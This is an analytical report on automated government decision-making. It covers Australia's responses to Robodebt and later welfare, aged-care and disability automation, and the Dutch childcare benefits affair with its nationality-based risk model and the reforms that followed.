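Parliament also acted against the tactic that had protected Robodebt from the courts. The government had appealed none of the roughly 210 cases it lost at the lower level of the old tribunal. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal on 14 October 2024. Its president can report a fault that affects many people to the minister, the department and the Administrative Review Council, a revived body that oversees the review system. The department then has three months to tell the council what it has done. The tribunal can also send important cases to a panel of senior members, and most other members must take account of the panel's rulings.

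These powers would have made it much harder for Human Services to lose cases without public attention. But the new tribunal publishes only a selection of its welfare decisions, so people now depend on it to notice which cases matter. It also hears second-level welfare cases in private, whereas the old tribunal heard them in public. The new tribunal had finished 4,358 welfare cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 welfare decisions by the end of July, or roughly one in forty.

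A 2025 law requires agency heads and their staff to assist the Commonwealth Ombudsman and gives the Ombudsman wider access to agency records. Carney is cautious about this reform because the Ombudsman already had strong powers in 2017 and chose not to use them.

The Ombudsman's later conduct is more encouraging. In August 2023, before the new law, the office published a report on whether another method of calculating welfare payments was lawful. In 2025 it published two critical reports on automated penalties for jobseekers, and by April 2026 it was investigating a new assessment tool in aged care. The office had avoided the legal question in 2017, but now raised it without waiting for a court. This change came from the people running the office at least as much as from the new law, so different leaders could reverse it.

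### What happened to the two recommendations on automation

Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a law setting one framework for automation in its services. Under this recommendation, people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek a review, departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

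Ministers could therefore accept both recommendations in November 2023 without promising a law or a regulator. The government's wording was also weaker than the Royal Commission's. It undertook to consider making algorithms transparent enough for independent scrutiny, which need not mean making them available.

A year later the government listed both recommendations as ongoing, and the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper. Officials spoke to 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions by January 2025. The paper's questions covered notifying people, reviewing decisions and checking systems before launch, but Carney criticises it for not addressing who would monitor agencies and enforce the rules, which was the subject of recommendation 17.2.

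The work then stalled. After its re-election in May 2025, the Labor government made productivity a priority, and its Productivity Commission advised pausing a separate plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. Carney reports a rumour that the proposals on government decisions were stuck in committees of officials who disagreed about monitoring and enforcement. BTW Media's account of the March 2026 update describes the framework and the audit work as ongoing.

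On 20 July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead development of a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, this was one of five AI safety priorities, alongside areas such as workplace safety and retail pricing. The government was promising to start writing a framework it had agreed to consider 32 months earlier, when it accepted recommendation 17.1. Carney found too little detail in the announcement to be optimistic.

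Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single government-wide standard, under which agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk ones and offer a fast review. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (2026), adds that agencies would have to assess risks beforehand and, with some exceptions, could not automate judgements that involve discretion. The site records the bill's introduction but no votes on it. Labor has a majority in the lower house, so the bill cannot pass without government support.

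The federal government has some rules on automation, so Chaney slightly overstated the problem in telling parliament that there were "still no guardrails" across government, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported. Federal agencies must follow an official policy on the responsible use of AI, which since December 2025 has required them to make someone accountable for each use and to assess its risks. They must also publish statements about how they use AI, though researchers who checked in early 2026 found patchy compliance. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will soon require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people.

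| Response | Level of reform | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of debts based solely on averaged income | One system stopped | Still in effect |
| New debt policy and no private collectors | Programme-specific fix | In effect |
| AI policy and transparency statements | Unenforceable guidance | In effect, unevenly followed |
| Duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies | Binding rule not yet in force | Starts on 10 December 2026 |
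| Legal framework for automated decisions (17.1) | None yet | In development |
| Body to audit automated decisions (17.2) | None yet | Not established |

The table omits the tribunal, the Ombudsman's powers and the budget rules, which apply across government but are not rules about automation. On 10 December the disclosure duty will arguably become Australia's first general safeguard, because the Information Commissioner can enforce the Privacy Act. The duty will take effect ten years after Robodebt was exposed, and it is very narrow. An agency may have to disclose that it uses automation, but it will not have to explain how the system works, show that it is accurate or let anyone overrule it.

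### Jobseeker penalties ignored a change in the law

The lessons of Robodebt do not seem to have spread from the agency that ran it to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which did not check in time whether its own software followed the law. Since 2018 the department had run the Targeted Compliance Framework, a points system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. Until April 2022 the law required the department to cancel some people's payments. Parliament then made cancellation discretionary, so an official had to consider each case, but the software went on cancelling payments automatically.

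The cancellations continued throughout the Royal Commission's hearings on Robodebt. The Ombudsman later found that the department had taken ten months to pause them after recognising the problem. The department had also gone more than three years without introducing the framework that the 2022 law required to protect people from digital errors. The new tribunal did not detect the problem.

In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would always take part in decisions to penalise people. Some of the most severe penalties were due to resume on 26 October 2026, after a suspension of more than two years. According to *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), the department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

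### Parliament settled another error retrospectively

A dispute over *income apportionment* tested the new tribunal almost immediately. A person's pay period often overlaps two of the fortnights used to calculate welfare payments, so Services Australia has to decide how much of the pay belongs to each. Its computers had applied the law incorrectly for years, and at least 100,000 people were paid too much or too little. Most of the errors were small, but they accumulated.

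The early warnings worked much better than they had under Robodebt. After the old tribunal ruled against the department in 2024, officials fairly quickly stopped recovering the affected debts. That December the new tribunal's president referred the issue to the Administrative Review Council, the first systemic issue the tribunal had referred there. But the council declined to hold an inquiry, and in 2025 parliament resolved the matter with retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary.

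The government had some excuse, because the tribunal and the Federal Court disagreed about the correct method, and one Federal Court judge dissented before the High Court settled the question in 2026. Still, the case shows a limit of relying on the courts. Robodebt ended because it was unlawful, but a government that can change the law retrospectively can make an unlawful scheme lawful.

### An assessment tool that assessors could not override

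The clearest new parallel with Robodebt is in aged care. In November 2025 the government made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory. This software determines how much support an older person qualifies for. Assessors collected the information but could not change the result, even when they thought it was wrong. The tool placed some people in a lower category of support after they asked for a new assessment because their health had declined.

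A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review since the tool was introduced. That figure does not give an error rate, because people can dispute correct decisions and many who receive wrong ones never complain. The inability to override the tool is more worrying, since the Royal Commission had blamed Robodebt's harm partly on removing people from the process.

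Opposition and crossbench senators passed a bill to ensure that the tool would support assessors' judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed it by the July announcement. By September the government had made a narrower concession, which Chaney said applied only to "clearly incorrect" results and only in aged care.

The government at least responded faster than it had to Robodebt. It partly changed the tool within about ten months of introducing it, whereas Robodebt had continued for three years after its exposure. An active Ombudsman and a Senate that the government did not control probably explain much of the difference. But the government had launched a compulsory system without a human override less than three years after the Royal Commission's report.

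### Disability insurance moved towards more automation

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities, and its decisions often depend on individual circumstances. In December 2025, Wilkie (2025), another independent member of parliament, objected to news that the agency running the scheme would largely automate people's support plans from mid-2026. A government bill that year then went further by allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations", which it defined to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

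The government's explanatory memorandum describes the change as a safe and transparent way to automate particular administrative actions. It says officials would keep an important role, people would keep their rights of review, and notices would tell them when a computer program had made a decision. Carney finds the notices promising if people can understand them well enough to act on them. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, thought the bill would make automated decisions harder to review and called for much stronger protection against unlawful ones.

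The bill is hard to reconcile with the Royal Commission's view that human judgement is vital in services such as welfare. Rules can settle whether someone is old enough for a benefit, but evaluative determinations involve questions on which reasonable officials might differ. Chaney's bill would generally forbid agencies to automate such judgements. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argued that, with the new automated tools, even the tribunal could only order another assessment, after which the software would decide again. If so, later laws are weakening the tribunal soon after parliament strengthened it.

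Agencies have also been slow to tell the public what they automate. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. Some of the rest may never have used their authority. But none of the 23 published a policy explaining how it used automation, although a national scheme already requires agencies to publish information about their work. The disclosure duty that starts on 10 December will need active enforcement to work better than that scheme.

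### Would the reforms stop another Robodebt?

Carney tested the reforms against two imagined future schemes, one with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality and one based on machine learning or a large language model. He asked whether people would discover what the software was doing, whether they could get a review, whether a successful review would lead officials to correct everyone else's case, and whether exposure would make the government fix the scheme.

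He found that individuals' rights had much improved but protection against mass errors was weak. People might learn that a computer had made a decision but not how it was made. They could ask for a review, but only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts had reached the tribunal, and people still have to go through an internal review before the tribunal. Some steps do not count as decisions that anyone can appeal, such as the use of a secret statistical tool to assign unemployed people to different levels of help. The government said in May 2026 that it would replace the tool.

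Carney's main concern is speed. Staff had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while Robodebt could raise that many in a week. Services Australia gives itself 49 days for an internal review, and in that time a system running at Robodebt's peak rate would raise another 140,000 debts. If the case then reached the tribunal and led to a referral, the department would have three more months to respond, enough time for about 260,000 more. Even then, nobody could compel the department to correct the underlying fault.

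Carney therefore wants a regulator that looks for harm without waiting for complaints and can enforce its findings. He wants it to cover even systems that look low-risk, because the small fortnightly errors in income apportionment added up to a mass error. He also doubts that consultation before launch would help much, since no government will announce a large savings measure before its budget. A government could instead launch the measure as a trial and accept that the savings might shrink.

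The government gives a far more positive account in its *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. Ministers said that they had fully implemented 28 recommendations within a year and were on track to finish most of the recommendations by the end of 2024. Carney agrees that the government has largely completed the repairs to the accountability system, but identifies the framework for automated decisions as the main thing missing.

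They disagree about how much that omission matters. If every recommendation counts equally, the government could complete all 56 except 17.1 and 17.2 and report 96 per cent completion without adopting a general rule on automation. Carney, who ruled against Robodebt, is not neutral, but the jobseeker and aged care cases support him. Both involved departments that had not run Robodebt and software that left too little room for human judgement. The cases also suggest that he may underrate the value of exposure, since officials paused or altered both systems without a court order.

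Neither the completed reforms nor the proposed framework would remove the pressure that led officials to propose Robodebt, because Australian departments still have to find savings for the budget. An agency that delivers welfare but does not set welfare policy can find savings mainly by running its services more cheaply or pursuing recipients more aggressively. Automation appeals to the agency because it lets it do both.

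## How did the Dutch childcare benefits affair happen, and why did it take so long to surface?

Since 2005 the Netherlands has paid a childcare benefit to parents who work, study or are training for a job. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. A division of the tax authority pays the money in advance, often before anyone has checked the claim, and settles the final amount the following year. Parents who received too much have to repay the excess. The benefit rises with the cost of childcare and falls with income, so the poorest families usually get the most and have the most to lose if something goes wrong.

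The tax authority harmed parents through three practices that accounts of the affair often treat as one. It took back a whole year's benefit over small errors, investigated groups of parents as likely fraudsters, and chose which applications to check with a machine-learning model that used nationality as an input.

### A small shortfall could cost a year's benefit

Parents had to prove that they had paid all their childcare costs, including the share that the benefit did not cover. If a payment fell short or a signature was missing, the tax authority could set the whole year's benefit to zero and demand all of it back. In 2020, a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, questioned ministers and officials under oath about this "all-or-nothing" approach and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice").

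An appendix to the report describes one woman's case. Her childcare in 2013 cost €11,891.00, and she could prove she had paid all but €115.44 of it, just under 1 per cent. The tax authority set her benefit for the year at zero. Her advances had exceeded her total costs, so the decision required her to repay more than €11,891. Some of that was a genuine overpayment, but leaving out the costs she could not prove would have lowered her benefit by €115.44 at most.

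Officials often reopened several years at once. If the same woman had been €115.44 short in each of three similar years, she would have owed more than €35,600 over a total shortfall of €346. Real debts could be this large. In a Tweede Kamer debate in the 2018–19 session, one speaker described parents who had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

The law did not clearly require the tax authority to set the benefit at zero when parents had not paid their own contribution. In 2009 the authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could do so. He advised assessing each case individually and thought a proportionate award was possible, though he also thought a case could be made for the strict approach. The tax authority chose the strict approach because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and later applied the same approach to administrative mistakes.

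Officials also lacked a general power to make exceptions. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had recommended a hardship clause in 2004, but the government refused. It argued in effect that the benefits division had to follow a fixed routine and that exceptions would disrupt it.

Repayment terms were much harsher if officials decided that a debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". Other debtors could ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. Parents with this label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or nearly €1,500 a month in the three-year example. Those who fell behind could lose their car or home.

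The tax authority gave the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. Officials later reviewed a sample and judged 94 per cent of the labels in it unjustified by current standards. A memo from February 2016 had proposed clearing 7,000 requests for payment plans by labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, without any check. Staff could have applied this rule by comparing each debt with €3,000, without a complex algorithm. The committee could not establish whether they had followed the memo.

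### Investigators went after whole groups of parents

In spring 2013 the Dutch press reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and health benefits. The case led ministers to demand tougher action against benefit fraud in general, although it did not involve childcare. The benefits division received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongful payments. Its managers ran the division according to this target until 2019.

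The tax authority also set up a team to pursue "facilitators", such as childminding agencies that organised fraud on a large scale, but in practice officials often acted against the parents who used an agency. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), an investigation for the National Ombudsman, reconstructed what happened to about 232 families who used the same agency. Inspectors had found gaps and contradictions in the childminders' timesheets, but had not established that anyone's benefit was wrong. They advised inviting the parents in individually. The benefits division instead decided to stop every family's benefit and ask for evidence afterwards.

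The letters to parents were confusing. On 15 July 2014 the division told them that their benefit would end on 1 September, and six days later it asked them to prove that they were entitled to it. A formal decision on 21 August confirmed their entitlement for January to August, but another on 21 November denied them any benefit for the whole of 2014.

The all-or-nothing rule explains the reversal. Most parents could not afford childcare once the benefit stopped. The tax authority then held that they had failed to pay the year's full costs, and reclaimed the money for the months before the stop. In many cases it also reclaimed benefits for 2012 or 2013. Officials did not tell parents which documents were missing or give anyone a second chance to supply them. The families filed 390 objections, and the division missed the legal deadline on 41 per cent of them, by an average of 18 months.

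Senior officials knew that honest parents would suffer. In 2015 they noted a "dilemma" about an approach to a group in which 80 per cent were supposedly in the wrong and 20 per cent were not, and they planned to raise it with ministers. The parliamentary committee found no data to support the 80 per cent figure, and no sign that ministers ever heard about the dilemma. In the case of the 232 families, the fraud team had investigated the agency and concluded that it had not committed fraud.

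### What the risk model did and did not decide

The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). From 2013, the model gave each new application a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled past incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.

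Each month staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The tax authority also gave a slightly different account, in which staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then added those with the next highest scores.

A high score from the model could delay a payment while staff examined the application, usually after asking the parent for documents. The model did not set benefits, declare anyone a fraudster or reclaim money. But staff could not see which indicators had produced the score, and someone who knows only that the computer has flagged a file as suspicious may well look harder for faults.

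One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Records show that the model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. Not being a citizen raised the score, but the head of the benefits division said this could not produce a high score by itself. The model did not use dual nationality and treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch.

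Nationality has some bearing on eligibility for the benefit, because foreigners must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive it. But the model used nationality as an indicator and had no indicator for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. By then the tax authority had removed the nationality indicator, because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

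Staff also searched by nationality without the model. In January 2014, in response to a tip about false tax deductions involving 120 to 150 people, they requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently claimed benefits. The search returned 6,047 people who had applied for childcare benefit. The staff's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, after two identity numbers from an earlier fraud case became active again, they ran a similar search that returned 363 Bulgarians.

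### How much of the harm did the algorithm cause?

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the affair as algorithmic discrimination. Its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), says that racial profiling was "baked into the design" of the system and that the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result".

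The official documents support the charge of discrimination, although the Dutch government pointed out in January 2021 that the regulator had found discrimination by nationality, not race. The documents do not support the claim that the model caused the harm. The tax authority adopted the all-or-nothing rule four years before it had the model. It also told the regulator that the model did not select the group cases, though the fraud team sometimes looked up risk scores after receiving a tip. The tax authority had misled the regulator before, but the numbers are consistent with its account. If staff checked 100 applications selected by the model each month, they would have checked about 8,400 from 2013 to 2019, far fewer than the number of people labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. The comparison is rough because the label also covered other benefits and staff may have checked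 more than 100 applications in some months.

Even without the model, the tax authority would have stopped the 232 families' benefits and reclaimed whole years of payments over small errors. But a parent whom the model wrongly selected would have faced a delay, a demand for paperwork and perhaps a small correction if there had been no all-or-nothing rule.

The model still mattered because it influenced which families officials checked, and under the all-or-nothing rule, a family could lose a year's benefit over a minor mistake. If two families made the same mistake, the one with the higher score was more likely to lose the benefit. The law and the way officials applied it determined how much families suffered.

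The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later parliamentary inquiry, also put badly designed laws first. It treated discriminatory use of data as a serious but separate failure. Regulating algorithms alone would have left the most destructive rule in place, so seeing the affair mainly as an algorithm scandal leads to an incomplete remedy.

### Ten years from the rule to its repeal

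The table follows the definitions set out earlier. The first harm is approximate, and exposure came in two stages.

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| From 2009 | The tax authority applies the all-or-nothing rule | First harm |
| Late 2012 | Officials warn the responsible minister about the harsh effects of full reclaims | First internal warning |
| 2013 | The risk model and the fraud team start work | |
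| March 2017 | An internal legal memo recommends compensating the 232 families | |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports on the 232 families | Exposure and official finding, for one group |
| 2018–19 | Journalists and members of parliament uncover a wider problem | Exposure of the wider affair |
| November 2019 | An advisory committee finds institutional bias in the handling of the same families | |
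| December 2019 | Compensation reaches the first parents, and a proportionate rule replaces all-or-nothing | Redress and stop |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority reports on the use of nationality | |
| December 2020 | The parliamentary committee publishes *Ongekend onrecht* | Official finding, for the wider affair |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns | |
| February 2024 | The parliamentary inquiry publishes *Blind voor mens en recht* | |

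The government ended the rule 28 months after the Ombudsman's report. That is somewhat faster than the three years Australia took with Robodebt, but seven years had already passed since the first internal warning.

### The highest court made the rule harder to change

The Council of State advises on bills and is also the highest court for disputes over benefits. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, wanted to be lenient with one group of parents and collect only the contributions they had not paid. On 19 December the court upheld a decision to reclaim benefits in full. His officials then advised him that the law left no alternative, and he gave way.

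In June 2016 the court said it could not consider whether a reclaim was proportionate. The tax authority had argued that even a tolerance threshold, such as accepting proof that a parent had paid 95 per cent of the costs, would be arbitrary and might change how parents behaved.

The Dutch tax authority sought court rulings and won, whereas Australian officials in the Robodebt case avoided a ruling because they expected to lose. Each Dutch victory made the rule look more like a legal duty and less like a choice that officials had made in 2009.

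On 23 October 2019, the court reversed its earlier interpretation of the childcare law. It ruled that parents who had paid only part of their childcare costs could receive a partial benefit, and that the tax authority had to weigh the consequences for parents. Two weeks earlier, ministers had decided to develop a proportionate rule. Under the court's new interpretation, parliament had never needed to amend the law to spare parents from full reclaims.

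The head of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination in November 2021, just before the court published a review of its own conduct, according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

### Warnings got lost inside the government

The finance ministry ran the benefit, but the social affairs ministry was responsible for the rules, so each could wait for the other to act. In August 2013 social affairs officials told their minister, Lodewijk Asscher, that full repayment seemed a very heavy penalty for parents who had not known the rules. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, agreed and offered to speak to Asscher if their officials could not settle the matter. The officials did not settle it, nobody reminded Wiebes, and he forgot.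 Meanwhile, the social affairs ministry was designing a new system of paying for childcare, which the government abandoned in 2018.

The clearest internal warning about the group investigations came in March 2017, when a senior legal specialist in the benefits division told its managers in a memo that the division had made mistakes with the 232 families and should compensate them. The managers did not follow the advice, and nobody told Wiebes about it. The memo became public only in autumn 2020. The finance ministry had at first withheld the memo's most important passages from parliament.

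Five months after the memo, the Ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation, and officials again looked for a limited response. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017), a note to Wiebes, concerned the legal consequences of apologising. That September Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, accepted his officials' view that the case was isolated and already dealt with. The Ombudsman's report had shown how the division treated one group of parents, but ministers did not ask whether it had treated others the same way.

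The tax authority also gave the data protection authority false information. According to the tax publication Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. When the regulator asked about complaints of this kind in July 2017, the tax authority denied holding Dutch citizens' second nationalities or using nationality to select parents for extra checks. The head of the benefits division corrected the statement in April 2019.

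### Parliament helped to cause the affair and to expose it

Members of parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause and spent years demanding tougher action against fraud. When they began to ask about the people harmed by this approach, ministers repeatedly gave them late, incomplete or incorrect answers.

From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated the affair, while a few members of parliament kept pressing ministers. The journalists' questions led the tax authority to re-examine its case against the 232 families. On 4 June 2019, Snel learned that the evidence had been too weak and that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters.

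Even then he did not compensate them immediately. The government feared the legal risks and the cost of setting a precedent, so it waited for advice from an outside committee. Snel also let forced debt collection continue in other group cases until parliament objected in November. By 24 December the tax authority had compensated 280 of the 287 parents it then counted in the Ombudsman's case, but tens of thousands of others were still waiting for redress.

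In its report of 17 December 2020, the committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In its reply to the committee the same day, the Dutch government called the affair a "black page" in its history.

The 2024 inquiry examined 30 years of policy on benefit fraud to find out why this had happened. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen, and his colleagues concluded that the branches of the state had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", in the translation given by DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). They found that the patterns behind the affair were still present three years after the cabinet resigned, and warned that it could happen again tomorrow.

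## What did the Netherlands and the EU change, and has it lasted?

The Netherlands has abolished the rule that caused most of the harm and budgeted more than €11 billion for the affected families. It has done much less to control how the rest of the government uses algorithms. Ministers put off a binding national rule partly because they were waiting for the European Union's AI Act, and in 2026 the EU postponed the parts that cover benefits.

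### Redress is due to finish in 2027

About 69,600 parents have applied for compensation, including some whom officials allowed to apply after the deadline at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report from February. Every victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. The government has also paid up to €10,000 each to more than 115,000 children of victims.

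The number of victims is inexact. Officials gave each application a quick check and then a full assessment. About 14,800 parents, a third of all recognised victims, failed the check but passed the assessment. Officials may also have recognised some parents who were not victims. The tax authority had cut some parents' benefits because they had not answered its letters. If officials could find no copy of a letter, they accepted the parent's word that it had never arrived. In 2024 they learned that a record of many of these letters existed, and government auditors later examined it. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that the record might have affected some assessments, but says that officials will not reopen them. Ministers had deliberately chosen a generous policy after a scandal in which the state had assumed the worst of parents.

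Redress had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted a total of €11.3 billion. The full budget comes to about €258,000 for each recognised parent, more than six times the average award. Much of the difference covers payments to children and former partners, debts, help from local councils, claims for further damage, and an organisation with almost 1,900 full-time equivalent staff.

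Officials had finished nearly all the assessments by the end of 2025, but a large backlog remained at the later stages. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to members of parliament, reports 8,703 undecided objections. Judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79 per cent). By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had claimed for further damage, such as lost income, but only about 3,300 had a settlement or a decision.

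The government aims to complete financial compensation by the end of 2027. It considers this feasible but has warned that slow handling of objections, or a surge in complicated claims, could delay it. Ministers had made matters worse by repeatedly changing the system, which led some parents to wait in case a better scheme appeared. Since December 2025, parents have been able to claim for further damage through two simplified routes, which pay fixed amounts for particular kinds of harm and require parents only to show that the harm plausibly happened. If the government meets its target, the last payments will come ten years after the Ombudsman exposed the first cases and 18 years after the tax authority began applying the all-or-nothing rule.

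The redress process has also produced findings of racial discrimination, which go further than the data protection authority's finding on nationality. The Ministerie van Financiën reported that, by the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 parents' complaints and found unlawful racial discrimination in 28. In 27 of those 28 cases the discrimination was indirect, meaning that an apparently neutral practice had disadvantaged one group.

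### The benefits rules changed first

In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, 16 years after the Council of State had recommended one. The clause and the proportionate rule of December 2019 together removed the main cause of the harm. Both remain in force, though they apply only to this benefits programme.

But parents still receive the benefit in advance and may have to repay some of it. Governments have promised to abolish the benefit and pay childcare providers directly, which would spare parents these debts. They first aimed to do this in 2025, but by then they had postponed it to 2029.

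Parliament has been slower to adapt the General Administrative Law Act, the general law on official decisions. In a 2023 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, one member proposed strengthening people's legal position when an algorithm had caused a mistake. He also wanted every agency to tell people, within two years, which personal data and algorithms it had used in a decision about them. Three years later the government was still studying whether to amend the act. In June 2026 it promised parliament an update on the study in October, and in July it said only that the results should arrive before the end of the year.

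### Small fines and a small supervisor

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for using people's nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. In April 2022 it fined the agency another €3.7 million over a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. The fines showed that the regulator would punish a government agency, but they probably deterred officials less than they would have deterred a small company, because one part of the state was paying another.

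In 2023 the regulator opened a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. A member of parliament objected that the unit would be only an "expertise centre" and that the responsible minister was already lowering expectations because of its limited budget. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024) records planned funding of €3.6 million a year from 2025, about one three-thousandth of the budget for redress.

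The unit coordinates the work of several regulators, but the power to fine agencies still comes mainly from data protection law. The regulator continues to supervise the tax authority, the agency at the centre of the affair, through a multi-year programme that covers the tools used to select people for checks.

### A public register that nobody has to use

The government launched a public register of its algorithms in 2022, partly in response to a motion in parliament about the affair. The register held 109 algorithms in early 2023, about 340 in April 2024 and 1,000 by September 2025.

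A thousand entries may still be a small share of the total. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) asked 70 organisations about AI systems they were using or had used. They reported 433, only 5 per cent of which were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

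Ministries had agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The interior ministry's annual report, *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, states that they did so, with eight systems registered. They had also registered 160 "impactful" algorithms, which have direct legal consequences for people, up from 89 a year earlier. The figure of eight may be right, since many of the systems that the Court of Audit counted were experiments. But the ministries classified the systems themselves and had an incentive to call them low-risk, which could also explain the low total. The interior ministry has asked government auditors to check whether the register is accurate and complete.

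The benefits agency was among the later agencies to register their algorithms. It planned to do so only in 2026, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025).

Members of parliament have asked for a legal duty to register since at least 2023. The government first replied that it wanted to see the final text of the AI Act. It declined again in September 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. An internal note from the Dutch government (Nederlandse overheid, 2025) argued that a legal duty would slow the work down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) instead proposed agreements between agencies and standards that independent auditors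 could check.

The expense looks small compared with the cost of redress. A stronger argument for mandatory registration is that voluntary registration works least well with the agencies that have the most to hide.

### Rules for choosing whom to check

Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has generally forbidden decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. The EU adopted this rule in 2016, before the affair came to light, so it was not a response to it. The rule also does not apply to much of what benefits agencies do, because their software often only selects files for staff to examine.

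For a time it seemed that the rule might cover this too. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that an automated credit score could itself count as a decision. A Dutch member of parliament told colleagues that the state's lawyer now thought opaque risk profiles were very probably illegal unless a specific law allowed them. In October 2024 the data protection authority took a more permissive view, and set five conditions under which agencies could use software to select cases without a specific law:

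- The agency investigates and prevents discrimination before it uses the software.
- It tests for discrimination again at regular intervals.
- Nobody suffers legal consequences until a member of staff has meaningfully reviewed the case.
- Selection has no other serious effects on the person.
- If a decision follows, the person can find out that software selected them.

A small study of public agencies found that they met some of these conditions better than others. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the government's response to the study, reports that staff always examined a file before any decision. But agencies had taken only the first steps in testing for bias, and the decisions of those in the study did not mention that software had played a part. The study was too limited to describe every agency.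 Human review is also less reassuring than it sounds, because staff at the tax authority had also examined the applications that the risk model flagged.

Agencies can also carry out a human rights impact assessment, using a questionnaire about an algorithm's purpose, its data and the rights it might affect. Researchers at Utrecht University designed the questionnaire for the government in 2021. In 2022 the Tweede Kamer asked the government to make the assessments compulsory for algorithms used to judge people, but they remained voluntary for most agencies. An evaluation that the government sent to parliament in July 2026 found that the assessments varied widely in depth, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

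### Student grant checks repeated the discrimination

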